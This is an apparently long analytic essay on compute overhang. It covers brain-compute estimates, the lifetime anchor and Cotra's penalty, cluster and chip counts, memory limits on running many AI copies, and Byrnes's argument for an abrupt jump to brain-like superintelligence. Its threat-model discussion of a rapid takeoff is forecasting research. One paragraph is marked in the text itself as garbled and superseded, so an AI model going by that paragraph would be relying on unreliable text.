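# Compute overhang if machine learning suddenly reached human sample efficiency

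## Sample efficiency, the lifetime anchor and compute overhang

A compute overhang exists when far more computing power is available than a newly found method needs. People who forecast AI progress use the idea to ask how fast events could move after a breakthrough. One version of the idea compares people with today's AI systems. A child learns to talk from a few years of conversation, while a large language model, a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in a vast body of text, trains on more words than anyone could read in a lifetime. Training the largest of these models also probably takes more computation than a brain performs between birth and adulthood. The brain therefore seems to learn much more efficiently than any method engineers have devised. If someone found a similarly efficient method after the industry had built its giant data centres, developers could run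 it at a scale no brain has ever had, though what would follow is far from obvious.

### Two kinds of efficiency

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format that computers use for scientific work. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. AI developers use computation for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the model afterwards. The quantities vary so widely that researchers mostly describe them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

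A learner has high sample efficiency, or data efficiency, if it needs little data or experience to reach a given level of skill. It has high compute efficiency if it needs little computation to get there. A substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout a message, shows the difference. About thirty letters of the message are usually enough to determine the key, because only one key will turn them into English. A machine that tried the keys one by one would therefore need very little data, but it would have up to 26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1, or about 4 × 10^26, keys to try. A machine given a whole enciphered novel could instead count how often each symbol occurs, match the most common to E and the next to T, and so on. It would have most of the key after roughly a million operations, but it would need far more data. A human codebreaker with a pencil can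 solve the cipher with little data and little computation, by guessing at short words and common endings in a few hundred letters.

To count as brain-level in the sense that matters for a compute overhang, a learning algorithm has to reach adult human competence with about as much data and about as much computation as a human uses in one lifetime. "Human sample efficiency" covers only the data. A program might learn chemistry from a single textbook by testing trillions of candidate explanations for every page, which would leave no computing power to spare.

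### What a brain computes, and what an upbringing costs

The estimate of the brain's computing power used in this literature comes from Carlsmith (2020), a philosopher working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, he consulted more than thirty experts and tried four methods of estimation. The one he relies on most starts from the brain's mechanisms. A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and a signal crosses each one 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes roughly 10^13 to 10^15 crossings a second. If reproducing the effect of each crossing takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

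Carlsmith gives less weight to a second method, which scales up from artificial systems that imitate the retina or the visual cortex. A third method starts from the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, which means the brain's energy budget limits how much computation it can do. Partly for this reason, he thinks there is a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s to match the brain. He only sketches a fourth method, based on the brain's internal communication bandwidth. Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software.

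The estimate is of how much arithmetic would be enough, and a cleverer program might need less. It does not depend on neurons doing anything like floating-point arithmetic. It also leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, which often limit a system before arithmetic does.

In machine learning, running a model also takes much less compute than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP per image but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Estimating the compute needed to build a human-level system therefore requires a figure for training.

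The lifetime anchor estimates training compute by treating a human upbringing as a training run. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) takes a billion seconds, about 32 years, as the time an intelligent person needs to get from infancy to peak productivity. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. The choice of age matters much less, since stopping at sixteen only halves the total. In 2019, DeepMind used about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^24 estimate, to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

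### Cotra's penalty

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She built six hypotheses around different biological yardsticks. Three extrapolate from existing neural networks and have medians between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. The highest, at about 10^41, counts all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. The lifetime anchor is by far the lowest. She multiplied its 10^24 by a penalty for machines being worse learners than brains, with a median of about 1,000 and a very wide spread, which moved the middle of the estimate to about 10^27. She chose the factor "somewhat arbitrarily", but she had four reasons for making it large.

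Existing models need far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra converts into about 100 lifetimes of reading. AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Cotra also points out that a larger model needs more compute to process each second of experience, and more seconds of experience to train. A machine that needs ten times the brain's FLOP/s to run might therefore need something like a hundred times the brain's lifetime FLOP to train.

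Her third argument is an analogy with other technology. Human artefacts tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts in operation, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much in manufacture, and a lifetime of learning seems more like manufacture than operation. Her last argument is that babies do not start from nothing. Evolution may have given them a feel for faces, solid objects and the structure of language. Engineers would have to work out how to build this into a model, or else let the model learn it through extra training.

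| Brain estimate | One lifetime (10^9 seconds) | With Cotra's median penalty (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP |

Even after the penalty, Cotra gave the hypothesis only about 5% of her total weight. Her main objection was that rich companies could already have afforded a training run of the size it implied, and one of them would presumably have done it if it would have worked. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of everything between that and 10^27, which removed about 30% of the distribution. She also saw no quick path to a dramatic improvement in sample efficiency.

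That 5% is a judgement about what the algorithms of 2020 could do with a few years of tinkering, so it is a poor guide to what would follow if someone found a better one. Cotra writes that one of the likelier ways for the lifetime anchor to come true is for researchers to design a large model that learns as efficiently as a human baby. The objection from unspent money also loses its force in that case, because no company could have bought a training run for an algorithm that nobody had.

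Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, makes this reply and then disputes the penalty itself. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm that is quite unlike today's neural networks and that people could understand and will eventually work out. A machine running that algorithm should need about as much data as a person does, so the comparison with GPT-3 would not apply. He argues that the analogy with manufacturing counts the same handicap twice, because Carlsmith had already allowed for silicon's inefficiency when he converted synapses into FLOP. Byrnes expects the factor to fall well below 1 once engineers have had a few years to optimise. Carlsmith's figure is roughly the compute needed to imitate neurons, and Byrnes thinks imitation is a wasteful way to run an algorithm one understands. A laptop can multiply two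 numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. On these assumptions, he finds it plausible (a probability above about 25%) that training would cost less than $10 million.

Apart from the free arithmetic, the double-counting point seems right to me. The calculator analogy is fair for whatever part of the brain's activity only supports its computation.

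*[Correction: the paragraph just above is garbled. Delete it and use the next one in its place.]*

The double-counting point looks sound, and the calculator analogy is fair for whatever part of the brain's activity is only implementation detail. But Byrnes does not address Cotra's fourth reason. If children learn quickly largely because of what evolution built in, an algorithm copied without that part would learn less than a human does from a lifetime of data. Nobody knows how large that part is, so both 10^24 and 10^27 remain plausible.

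### Where "overhang" comes from

The term grew out of an argument about software. Futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff had argued that human-level AI would follow within a few decades once hardware as powerful as a brain became cheap. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), presented at a conference in Munich, examined their argument. Sandberg summarized the paper on his blog the next day in *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010).

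If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the biggest machine its makers can afford. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for better chips. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving for years after it is good enough for human-level AI, while researchers still lack the necessary idea. When they find it, this "hardware overhang" will let the AI's owners immediately run many copies, or faster or larger ones. Sandberg concluded that the arrival of human-level AI would be sharper if it came late than if it came early, when it would be gradual.

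Part of his evidence was that a billionfold growth in hardware since 1970 had brought no comparable growth in machine intelligence. Deep learning has since turned extra hardware into ability far more reliably than that record suggested. Today's methods can use all the compute that developers can give them, so an overhang of Sandberg's kind would now have to come from a different and much more efficient method.

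Salamon (2011) also concluded that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available when the software arrives may run AIs far faster than human thought. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the term "computing overhang" in 2012, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, explained it to a general audience as a glut of cheap computing power on which AIs could copy themselves until they outnumbered people.

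Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, included the idea in a simple model. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard improvement is. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that recalcitrance could be very low if only one last insight is missing. It could also be low because a project can buy orders of magnitude more hardware. Both conditions hold in an overhang after a sudden algorithmic discovery.

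### Three things people mean by it

"Compute overhang" has no settled meaning. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that the writer's friends gave different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" meant, and it advises people to define the term or avoid it. Three meanings matter for a jump in learning efficiency.

One concerns training before human-level AI exists. A commenter on that post describes it as the case where developers have not yet scaled their training runs to the largest feasible size when somebody finds an algorithm that will reach human-level AI. The size of this overhang is the ratio between the largest feasible run and the run the algorithm needs.

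Overhang can also refer to how many copies of a system existing hardware could run. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term this way, as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time the software does. Suppose a cluster trains a brain-level algorithm on a billion seconds of experience in one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster processes experience about 11,600 times as fast as a person does. If working takes as much compute per second as learning, the same cluster can run about 11,600 human-speed workers once training ends. The brain's FLOP/s cancel out of this calculation, so Carlsmith's uncertainty about that figure does not affect the result.

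Cotra's penalty does. If training takes 1,000 times the computation and running does not, a cluster big enough to finish training in a day can run more than eleven million copies. An inefficient learner therefore leaves less room for bigger training runs, and yet whoever can afford to train it ends up with more workers. (Whether a cluster could compress a lifetime into a day is a separate matter. Byrnes, taking AlphaStar's two-week run as his guide, estimated 140 days.)

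The third meaning is used in the debate about pausing AI development. If governments or companies halted large training runs while factories kept making chips, the largest possible run would keep growing, and developers could jump to it when the halt ended. This overhang requires no new algorithm, only a gap between the runs developers do and the runs they could do. The *Taboo* post proposes a similar meaning as the best single definition: the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

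### The scenario as a conditional

The scenario combines the first two meanings. If someone suddenly finds an algorithm that reaches adult human competence with about one lifetime of data and one lifetime of computation, and that keeps improving with more of either, then whoever controls a large cluster could soon build a system well beyond human ability. This argument depends on five premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

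1. The algorithm exists in a form that people (or AI systems) can find and write down. Brains show that efficient learning is physically possible. They do not show that the trick is compact, and it might consist largely of detail that evolution accumulated.
2. It is efficient in data. This is the premise in the scenario's name, and the human example supports it best.
3. It is efficient in compute. If the algorithm saves on data by thinking much harder about each example, as the key-trying machine does with its thirty letters, the surplus shrinks or vanishes.
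4. It arrives suddenly. If efficiency improves by a factor of three here and five there, developers will spend each gain on larger runs, and the world will meet the intermediate systems first. A participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group raised a version of this worry: if extra hardware is cheap and useful, it would be surprising if projects were not already using a lot of it.
5. It scales beyond one lifetime. A person stops learning at some point for reasons of biology, and a machine need not. But the returns to a thousandth lifetime of experience could be large or close to nothing. If they are close to nothing, the cluster still yields a great many fast workers of human ability, and any route past that level has to come from their numbers, their speed and what they go on to invent.

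## How much spare compute there would be

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips on which developers train AI, makes a convenient unit for measuring how much compute such a discovery would leave over. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. One H100 therefore does about as much arithmetic as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, and the cluster does

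100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^20 FLOP/s.

A lifetime of 10^24 FLOP would take this cluster 10^24 ÷ 10^20 = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the cluster could run a little over 3,000 lifetimes a year.

That holds only if every chip runs at its rated speed all year, and none does. Chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and they stand idle while engineers repair equipment or change jobs. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs from public evidence, lowered his guess for chips running Anthropic's models from 60–70% of their rated speed to about 40%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports that large data centres draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. If chips reach 40% of their rated speed during a job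 and jobs fill 70% of the time, overall use is 28%, or roughly 30%.

| Cost of one lifetime | Time on 100,000 H100s, full use | Lifetimes per year, full use | Time at 30% use | Lifetimes per year, 30% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 100 seconds | 320,000 | 5.6 minutes | 95,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 3,200 | 9.3 hours | 950 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 11.6 days | 32 | 39 days | 9.5 |

Poor utilisation shrinks the surplus by a factor of about three, which is small compared with the 10,000-fold range in estimates of the compute used in a human lifetime. At the high end of that range, the cluster would take more than a month to run one lifetime, leaving little spare compute.

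A cluster of this size is no longer unusual. Epoch AI lists more than twenty sites that had passed the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by the middle of 2026, while the largest site in the world in August 2024 had 80,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has the equivalent of 81,000. At full use, that data centre could do the computation of one human lifetime of 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours.

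### Compared with today's training runs

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made an exception in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The total includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training on text. Kaplan credits fast algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

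If a human lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, a training run of 10^26 FLOP is enough for 100 lifetimes, a much smaller surplus than the word "overhang" tends to suggest. If a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP, there is no surplus. Even with the 10^24 estimate, if the new algorithm still carried Cotra's thousandfold penalty, it would need 10^27 FLOP, ten times what the run supplies.

The largest runs are probably bigger. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, and Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He expects the run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 1,500 lifetimes. His guesses deserve some caution, since he had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and cut that figure after Kaplan's post. Other companies may also use more compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026),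 a Chinese news report, says Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data.

The disclosure means that a typical training run contains fewer human lifetimes of compute than outsiders had thought, so the surplus within a run is smaller. But the run also takes up less of the available hardware, so a developer who found a method worth scaling up could scale it further. At 30% utilization, 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s 39 days, and the largest data centre now operating less than three days.

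Developers use the rest of that hardware to run experiments and serve customers, so "spare" compute here means compute they would have to divert from those uses. A company that had just found a brain-level learning algorithm would presumably be willing to do this, at least for a few months.

### Compared with clusters and with the world's chips

Large sites contain a mixture of chips, so Epoch AI converts them to H100 equivalents (H100e). Its *AI Chip Sales* explains that the conversion divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e. In late November 2026, the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,475,000 H100e. The next largest were OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1,019,000, and Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, with 818,000.

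An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so counting 10^15 FLOP/s for each H100e is cautious if a brain-level algorithm can work with 8-bit numbers. If the algorithm needs 16-bit numbers, that figure is too high for Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin. Nesov says they are 4.4 times faster at 8 bits than at 16, so an H100e of Rubin chips would manage less than half of 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

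At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100e, Colossus 2 can perform about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. It could do the arithmetic of a 10^24 FLOP human lifetime in 11 minutes at full use, or 38 minutes at 30% use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. The stock has probably more than doubled since then, if the 2.6-fold yearly growth reported in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* has continued. The table uses the older, firmer number and shows how many lifetimes each amount of compute contains, with the clusters at 30% use.

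| Compute available | Lifetime of 10^22 FLOP | Lifetime of 10^24 | Lifetime of 10^26 | 10^24 with Cotra's penalty (10^27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run of 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 H100s for a year | 95,000 | 950 | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Colossus 2 for 100 days | 380,000 | 3,800 | 38 | 3.8 |
| Colossus 2 for a year | 1.4 million | 14,000 | 140 | 14 |
| The world's AI chips as of January 2026, for a year | 14 million | 140,000 | 1,400 | 140 |

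For training, the most useful comparison is probably a 100-day run on Colossus 2. This is the largest run that one owner could attempt on one site within a few months, and it comes to nearly 4,000 lifetimes on the central estimate. Even this is optimistic, because a whole data centre does not necessarily work on a single training run, as Epoch AI notes in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch lists Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI.

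No single project could use all the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the leading AI laboratories do not use much of it. The chips are also spread across many sites. The 86 sites that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered in September 2026 held an estimated 44% of the total. The chips are more concentrated by country. About 72% of the compute that chipmakers have shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The bottom row of the table therefore shows the most that all developers together could do once the algorithm had spread.

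Errors in the hardware estimates barely matter here. Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales mostly extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central figure, while the uncertainty about how much compute a human lifetime of learning takes is thousands of times larger.

### The cost of fetching data

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and accelerators fetch far more slowly than they multiply. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, estimates that a brain uses 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over a 30-year "training run", along with 10^23 to 10^25 bytes of memory traffic. The brain can do both because each synapse stores its own strength where it is used. Cannell estimates that GPUs such as the H100 can handle two or three orders of magnitude less memory traffic than arithmetic.

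An H100 can move about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second to and from its main memory, roughly one byte for every 300 operations. If a lifetime really needs 10^24 bytes of traffic, 100,000 H100s need

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 3.35 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 35 days, where the arithmetic alone would take 2.8 hours. The cluster would get through about ten lifetimes a year at full use, and the 3,000 would disappear.

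Today's developers avoid most of this memory traffic by loading part of the model onto a chip once and applying it to many pieces of text before loading the next part. The traffic per piece then falls roughly in proportion to the number of pieces. A brain-level algorithm could do the same if it could learn from many streams of experience at once. If it had to take its experiences one after another, as a person does, memory traffic would cut the surplus by a factor of about 300, far more than ordinary poor utilisation would. A better understanding of the algorithm could also reduce the traffic, as Byrnes expects it to reduce the arithmetic, but nobody can estimate by how much in advance.

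### How many copies could run

By Carlsmith's central estimate, a copy working at human speed needs 10^15 FLOP/s, so one H100 could run one copy once training ends. At full use, the 100,000-chip cluster could run 100,000 human-speed workers, Colossus 2 about 1.5 million, and the world's chips as of January 2026 about 15 million. These numbers would be a hundred times larger if the true figure is 10^13 FLOP/s, and a hundred times smaller if it is 10^17. Running the chips at 30% of capacity would cut the number of workers by 70%. But the machines can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a full-time employee, so the two adjustments roughly cancel out in total hours worked.

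A 2024 forum post gave a much higher estimate. Its author considered a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a neural network has learned. An H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens per second with a model of that size, and Meta had trained one, Llama 3 70B, on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. If each running copy, or instance, needs 40 tokens per second, one chip can serve 2,000 ÷ 40 = 50 instances, and the training cluster could run 50 × 24,000 = 1.2 million. The author expected the same ratio to hold for a model of human-level ability.

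The number of copies depends on that expectation. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. At 40 tokens per second, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 5.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 180 times less than Carlsmith's figure for a brain. (As a check on the utilisation estimate, 2,000 tokens per second takes 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 28% of an H100's rated speed.) The post is about right if a human-level model needs that little compute, but if it needs as much as a brain, the same cluster can run at most 24,000 copies.

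One commenter objected that memory already limits the number of instances more than arithmetic does. Copies of a model can share one set of parameters, but each copy also needs its own working memory to store a record of the text it has read and written. For Llama 3 70B, this record grows by about 330 kilobytes per token in 16-bit numbers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 50 instances would get only 1.6 gigabytes each even if the parameters took up no room. That is enough for about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would make most office jobs difficult.

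The commenter's main example was a model the size of a brain, with 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse at the low end of Carlsmith's range. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 100 terabytes, the entire memory of 1,250 H100s. If each copy's working memory is only 1% of that size, or one terabyte, a million copies need 10^18 bytes of working memory. That would take 12.5 million H100s, about 500 times as many as Meta's cluster had. Meta's 24,000 chips could hold one shared set of parameters and the working memory of about 1,800 copies.

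Arithmetic as well as memory causes this drop from 1.2 million copies. A model with 10^14 parameters is about 1,400 times the size of Llama 3 70B, and it needs about 1,400 times as much arithmetic per token if it uses every parameter for each token. At 30% utilization and with unlimited memory, 24,000 H100s could run about 900 copies at 40 tokens per second, or 3,600 at 10 tokens per second, which is Cannell's estimate of the speed of human thought. Arithmetic and memory set similar limits for a model like this.

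Memory is clearly the tighter limit if the model uses only a few of its parameters at each step, as a brain does. If each of 10^14 synapses passes one signal per second and each signal takes one operation, a copy needs only 10^14 FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, the hardware would be fast enough to run 72,000 copies, but its memory would still hold only 1,800.

The same discussion also covered writing speed. A chip can process all the tokens of a long document together when it reads, but it has to write one token at a time, and for each one it may have to go through the copy's whole working memory again. The commenter calculated that a model with a large working memory could fall to about 1% of the chip's rated speed when it writes. Another participant replied that companies charge only three to five times as much for text a model writes as for text it reads, and estimated the real slowdown at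 three to ten times. The commenter answered that those prices reflect customers whose requests need little working memory. That seems right, because the price of answering a paragraph-long question is a poor guide to the cost of running a copy that has been working on a project for a month.

Chip designers have been working on this limit. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Estimates based on the H100 alone will therefore understate how many copies of a given model newer chips can run. But the index measures performance on current kinds of model, and a brain-sized learner might be limited by different parts of the hardware.

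The forum discussion did not work through how continued learning would affect memory needs. Copies of today's models can share one set of parameters because the models mostly stop learning when training ends. People keep learning at work, and the brain stores what it learns largely in its synapses. If each copy in this scenario likewise changed its own parameters as it learned, it would need its own 100 terabytes of memory, or 1,250 H100s.

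| What limits the number of copies | 24,000 H100s | Colossus 2 | The world's AI chips as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 70 billion parameters, 40 tokens per second | 1.2 million | 74 million | 750 million |
| Arithmetic, 10^14 parameters, 10 tokens per second | 3,600 | 220,000 | 2.3 million |
| Memory, 10^14 shared parameters, 1 terabyte per copy | 1,800 | 118,000 | 1.2 million |
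| Memory, 10^14 separate parameters per copy | 19 | 1,200 | 12,000 |

The two memory rows allow 80 gigabytes for each H100e, which is roughly right for the main chips on sale since the H100. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because each copy could store only its differences from a shared set of parameters. Developers already do this when they adapt one model for many customers. If the differences came to 1% of a copy's parameters, they would take up one terabyte, and the numbers would be close to those in the row above.

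## The case for an abrupt jump

Spare compute matters only once someone has an algorithm that can use it, and it matters most if that algorithm goes from obscurity to full strength before anyone can react. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects this to happen, and his fullest argument for it is in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is forum slang for an AI going from unimpressive to superintelligent within months or less. By "superintelligent", Byrnes means able to figure things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect superintelligence to develop smoothly from large language models, and that many of them treat foom as a joke. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, and that superintelligence will come from a different paradigm, or family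 of learning methods.

He calls the newcomer "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In the companion post, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he explains that he means a system that can invent things and carry out large projects by using the same algorithmic tricks as the brain, not a neuron-by-neuron simulation or a machine with human drives. It would learn a model of how the world works, use it to plan, and choose among plans by how much reward each seems likely to bring. The closest existing system he names is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and video games without knowing the rules in advance.

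### An algorithm that nobody has found

The argument starts from the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes argues that the whole sheet runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns to see, speak or plan depending on the signals that reach it. If he is right, human intelligence comes from a general method of learning.

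For readers who doubt this, Byrnes argues from the whole brain. The human genome, which has to specify the brain, is only about three billion letters long, or less than a gigabyte. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet one brain design, unmodified, produced farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with survival on the savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it.

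The fallback argument is hard to dispute as proof that some such algorithm is possible, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple. A gigabyte is tiny next to a trained language model but enormous next to the programs that train one, and it could hold many separate tricks. The idea that the core is uniform depends on the claim about the cortex, which is Byrnes's opinion about neuroscience. Researchers who see the mind as a collection of specialised modules would not accept it.

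He does not claim to know how the cortex works, and he thinks nobody else does. Dozens of theories assign jobs to the six layers, and they contradict one another. A correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that can see, talk and do science, and the existing theories have produced only toy simulations. (Some researchers disagree, and think that today's neural networks already do much of what the cortex does.)

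Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could exist without anyone having found it yet. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he lists wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He adds that statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

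He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has gone unproven since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a problem can resist everyone for a long time and still have an elegant answer. He expects language models to help in the search for the next paradigm, but only in the way a search engine or code editor does.

### One gaming card

Byrnes guesses that a single consumer graphics card would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed and to train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take at least a thousand times less compute than the language models of 2022 did. His example, OpenAI's GPT-4, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new method would need at most 2 × 10^22. That is a fiftieth of the central lifetime anchor of 10^24 and close to the bottom of the range that Carlsmith's estimates allow. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at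 full speed would finish such a run in 200 seconds.

He says the guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he does not defend it there. He comes closest to defending it in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where he gives 75% odds that a gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, the top gaming card of the time, could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He gives 85% odds that a top gaming PC of 2033 could do it at a fifth of human speed or better. Both estimates are for a mature version of the algorithm, about three years after the method becomes widely known.

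Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of signals crossing synapses. He prefers the low end for both the number of synapses (10^14) and how often each one passes a signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 crossings a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations per crossing. Byrnes picks 1, partly because he finds it plausible that much of a neuron's processing of its inputs amounts to a few logical ANDs and ORs. Because running an algorithm directly takes less compute than simulating the neurons that run it, he is comfortable dividing by a further factor of perhaps 100, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. He calls 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound". The RTX 4090 does about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

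The estimate gets down to 10^14 without the unexplained factor of 100, so that factor leaves a margin for error. If each crossing really takes 100 operations, the factor cancels the error. Byrnes later added an example from video games to show that a factor of this size is realistic. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly on a PC took a 3-gigahertz machine, but 1990s PCs running at 25 megahertz, about 120 times slower, played the same games well enough with looser imitations.

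Byrnes's estimate of memory is much further from the last section's figures, which put a brain-sized model with one byte per synapse at 100 terabytes. He thinks the brain stores far less. He assumes that about a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge a language model holds, such as vocabulary and facts about insects. GPT-3 would probably compress to about 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it holds a hundred times more of this knowledge than any person. A tenth of the cortex would then store about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex about 10.

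In 2024 Byrnes raised the ceiling to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He says the change makes little difference to his conclusions, but it matters for the single card, because an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Even with enough memory, a card that moves 10^12 bytes a second could read through 100 gigabytes only ten times a second, compared with a hundred times for 10 gigabytes.

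Cannell, whose memory-traffic estimate appeared in the last section, objected that the amount of information in a brain is irrelevant. He argued that a compact store takes more work to read, so a circuit that thinks efficiently has to be large. In the comments he estimated that one copy of a brain-sized model would need about 100 RTX 4090s. Byrnes answered with GPT-3, which uses roughly 3 × 10^11 operations to process one token and learn from it. By Byrnes's own estimate, a tenth of the cortex working for 0.3 seconds uses about 3 × 10^12. If these are similar amounts of thinking, GPT-3, the more compact system, needs a tenth as many operations.

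That reply compares thinking but not learning, where the brain has its advantage. Byrnes partly concedes this in his 2024 corrections. He accepts that a learner benefits from much more storage than its final knowledge takes up, because it can keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case the evidence starts to favour one of them. He thinks the brain needs the extra storage less than 1% of the time. But if that storage is what lets a child learn from so little data, an algorithm made to fit on a gaming card might lose its sample efficiency.

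### Do the figures fit together?

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that training would take perhaps a couple of weeks on something like ten H100s, and he thought a single gaming card might take many months. One estimate of the total compute is a thousandth of GPT-4's. Another is his upper bound for running the AI, 10^14 FLOP/s, multiplied by the twenty years it takes to raise a competent engineer, which gives 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The table shows how long each total would take at full speed, with the lifetime anchor for comparison. It has two columns for the gaming card because Nvidia rates the card about four times faster at multiplying matrices, the operation that dominates current AI, than at general arithmetic.

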